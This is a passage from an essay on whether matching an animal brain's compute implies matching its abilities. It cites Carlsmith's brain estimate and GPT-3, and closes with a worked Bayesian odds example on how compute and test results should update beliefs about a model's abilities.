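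A stronger claim is that a machine needs as much compute as an animal to match its abilities. But as with Carlsmith's bridge, an amount that is enough may be more than the minimum. The classifier probably used less compute than the bee to sort pictures. The claim may still be true of all a bee's abilities taken together, because nobody has built a machine that has them all.

A system with as much computing power as a mouse's brain won't necessarily have a mouse's abilities. GPT-3 could produce only gibberish before training and could write essays afterward, but it performed the same number of operations per token throughout, so its position on the scale of animal brains never changed. Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain avoids this objection because it assumes the right program, but for the same reason we can't use it to judge whether engineers have found one.

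Compute can also be weak evidence of ability. Among similar systems of about the same age, those with more compute usually do better, so learning how much a system has should change our expectations a little. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a new model can reliably judge whether two things are the same. Suppose also that models with this ability are twice as likely to have the new model's level of compute as models without it. Learning the new model's compute then doubles the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%.

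Now suppose the model passes a test that 90% of models with the ability pass, but only 10% of those without it. This multiplies the odds by nine, making them 18 to 4, and raises the probability to 82%. If we had known nothing about the model's compute, the same result would have raised the probability from 20% to 69%.
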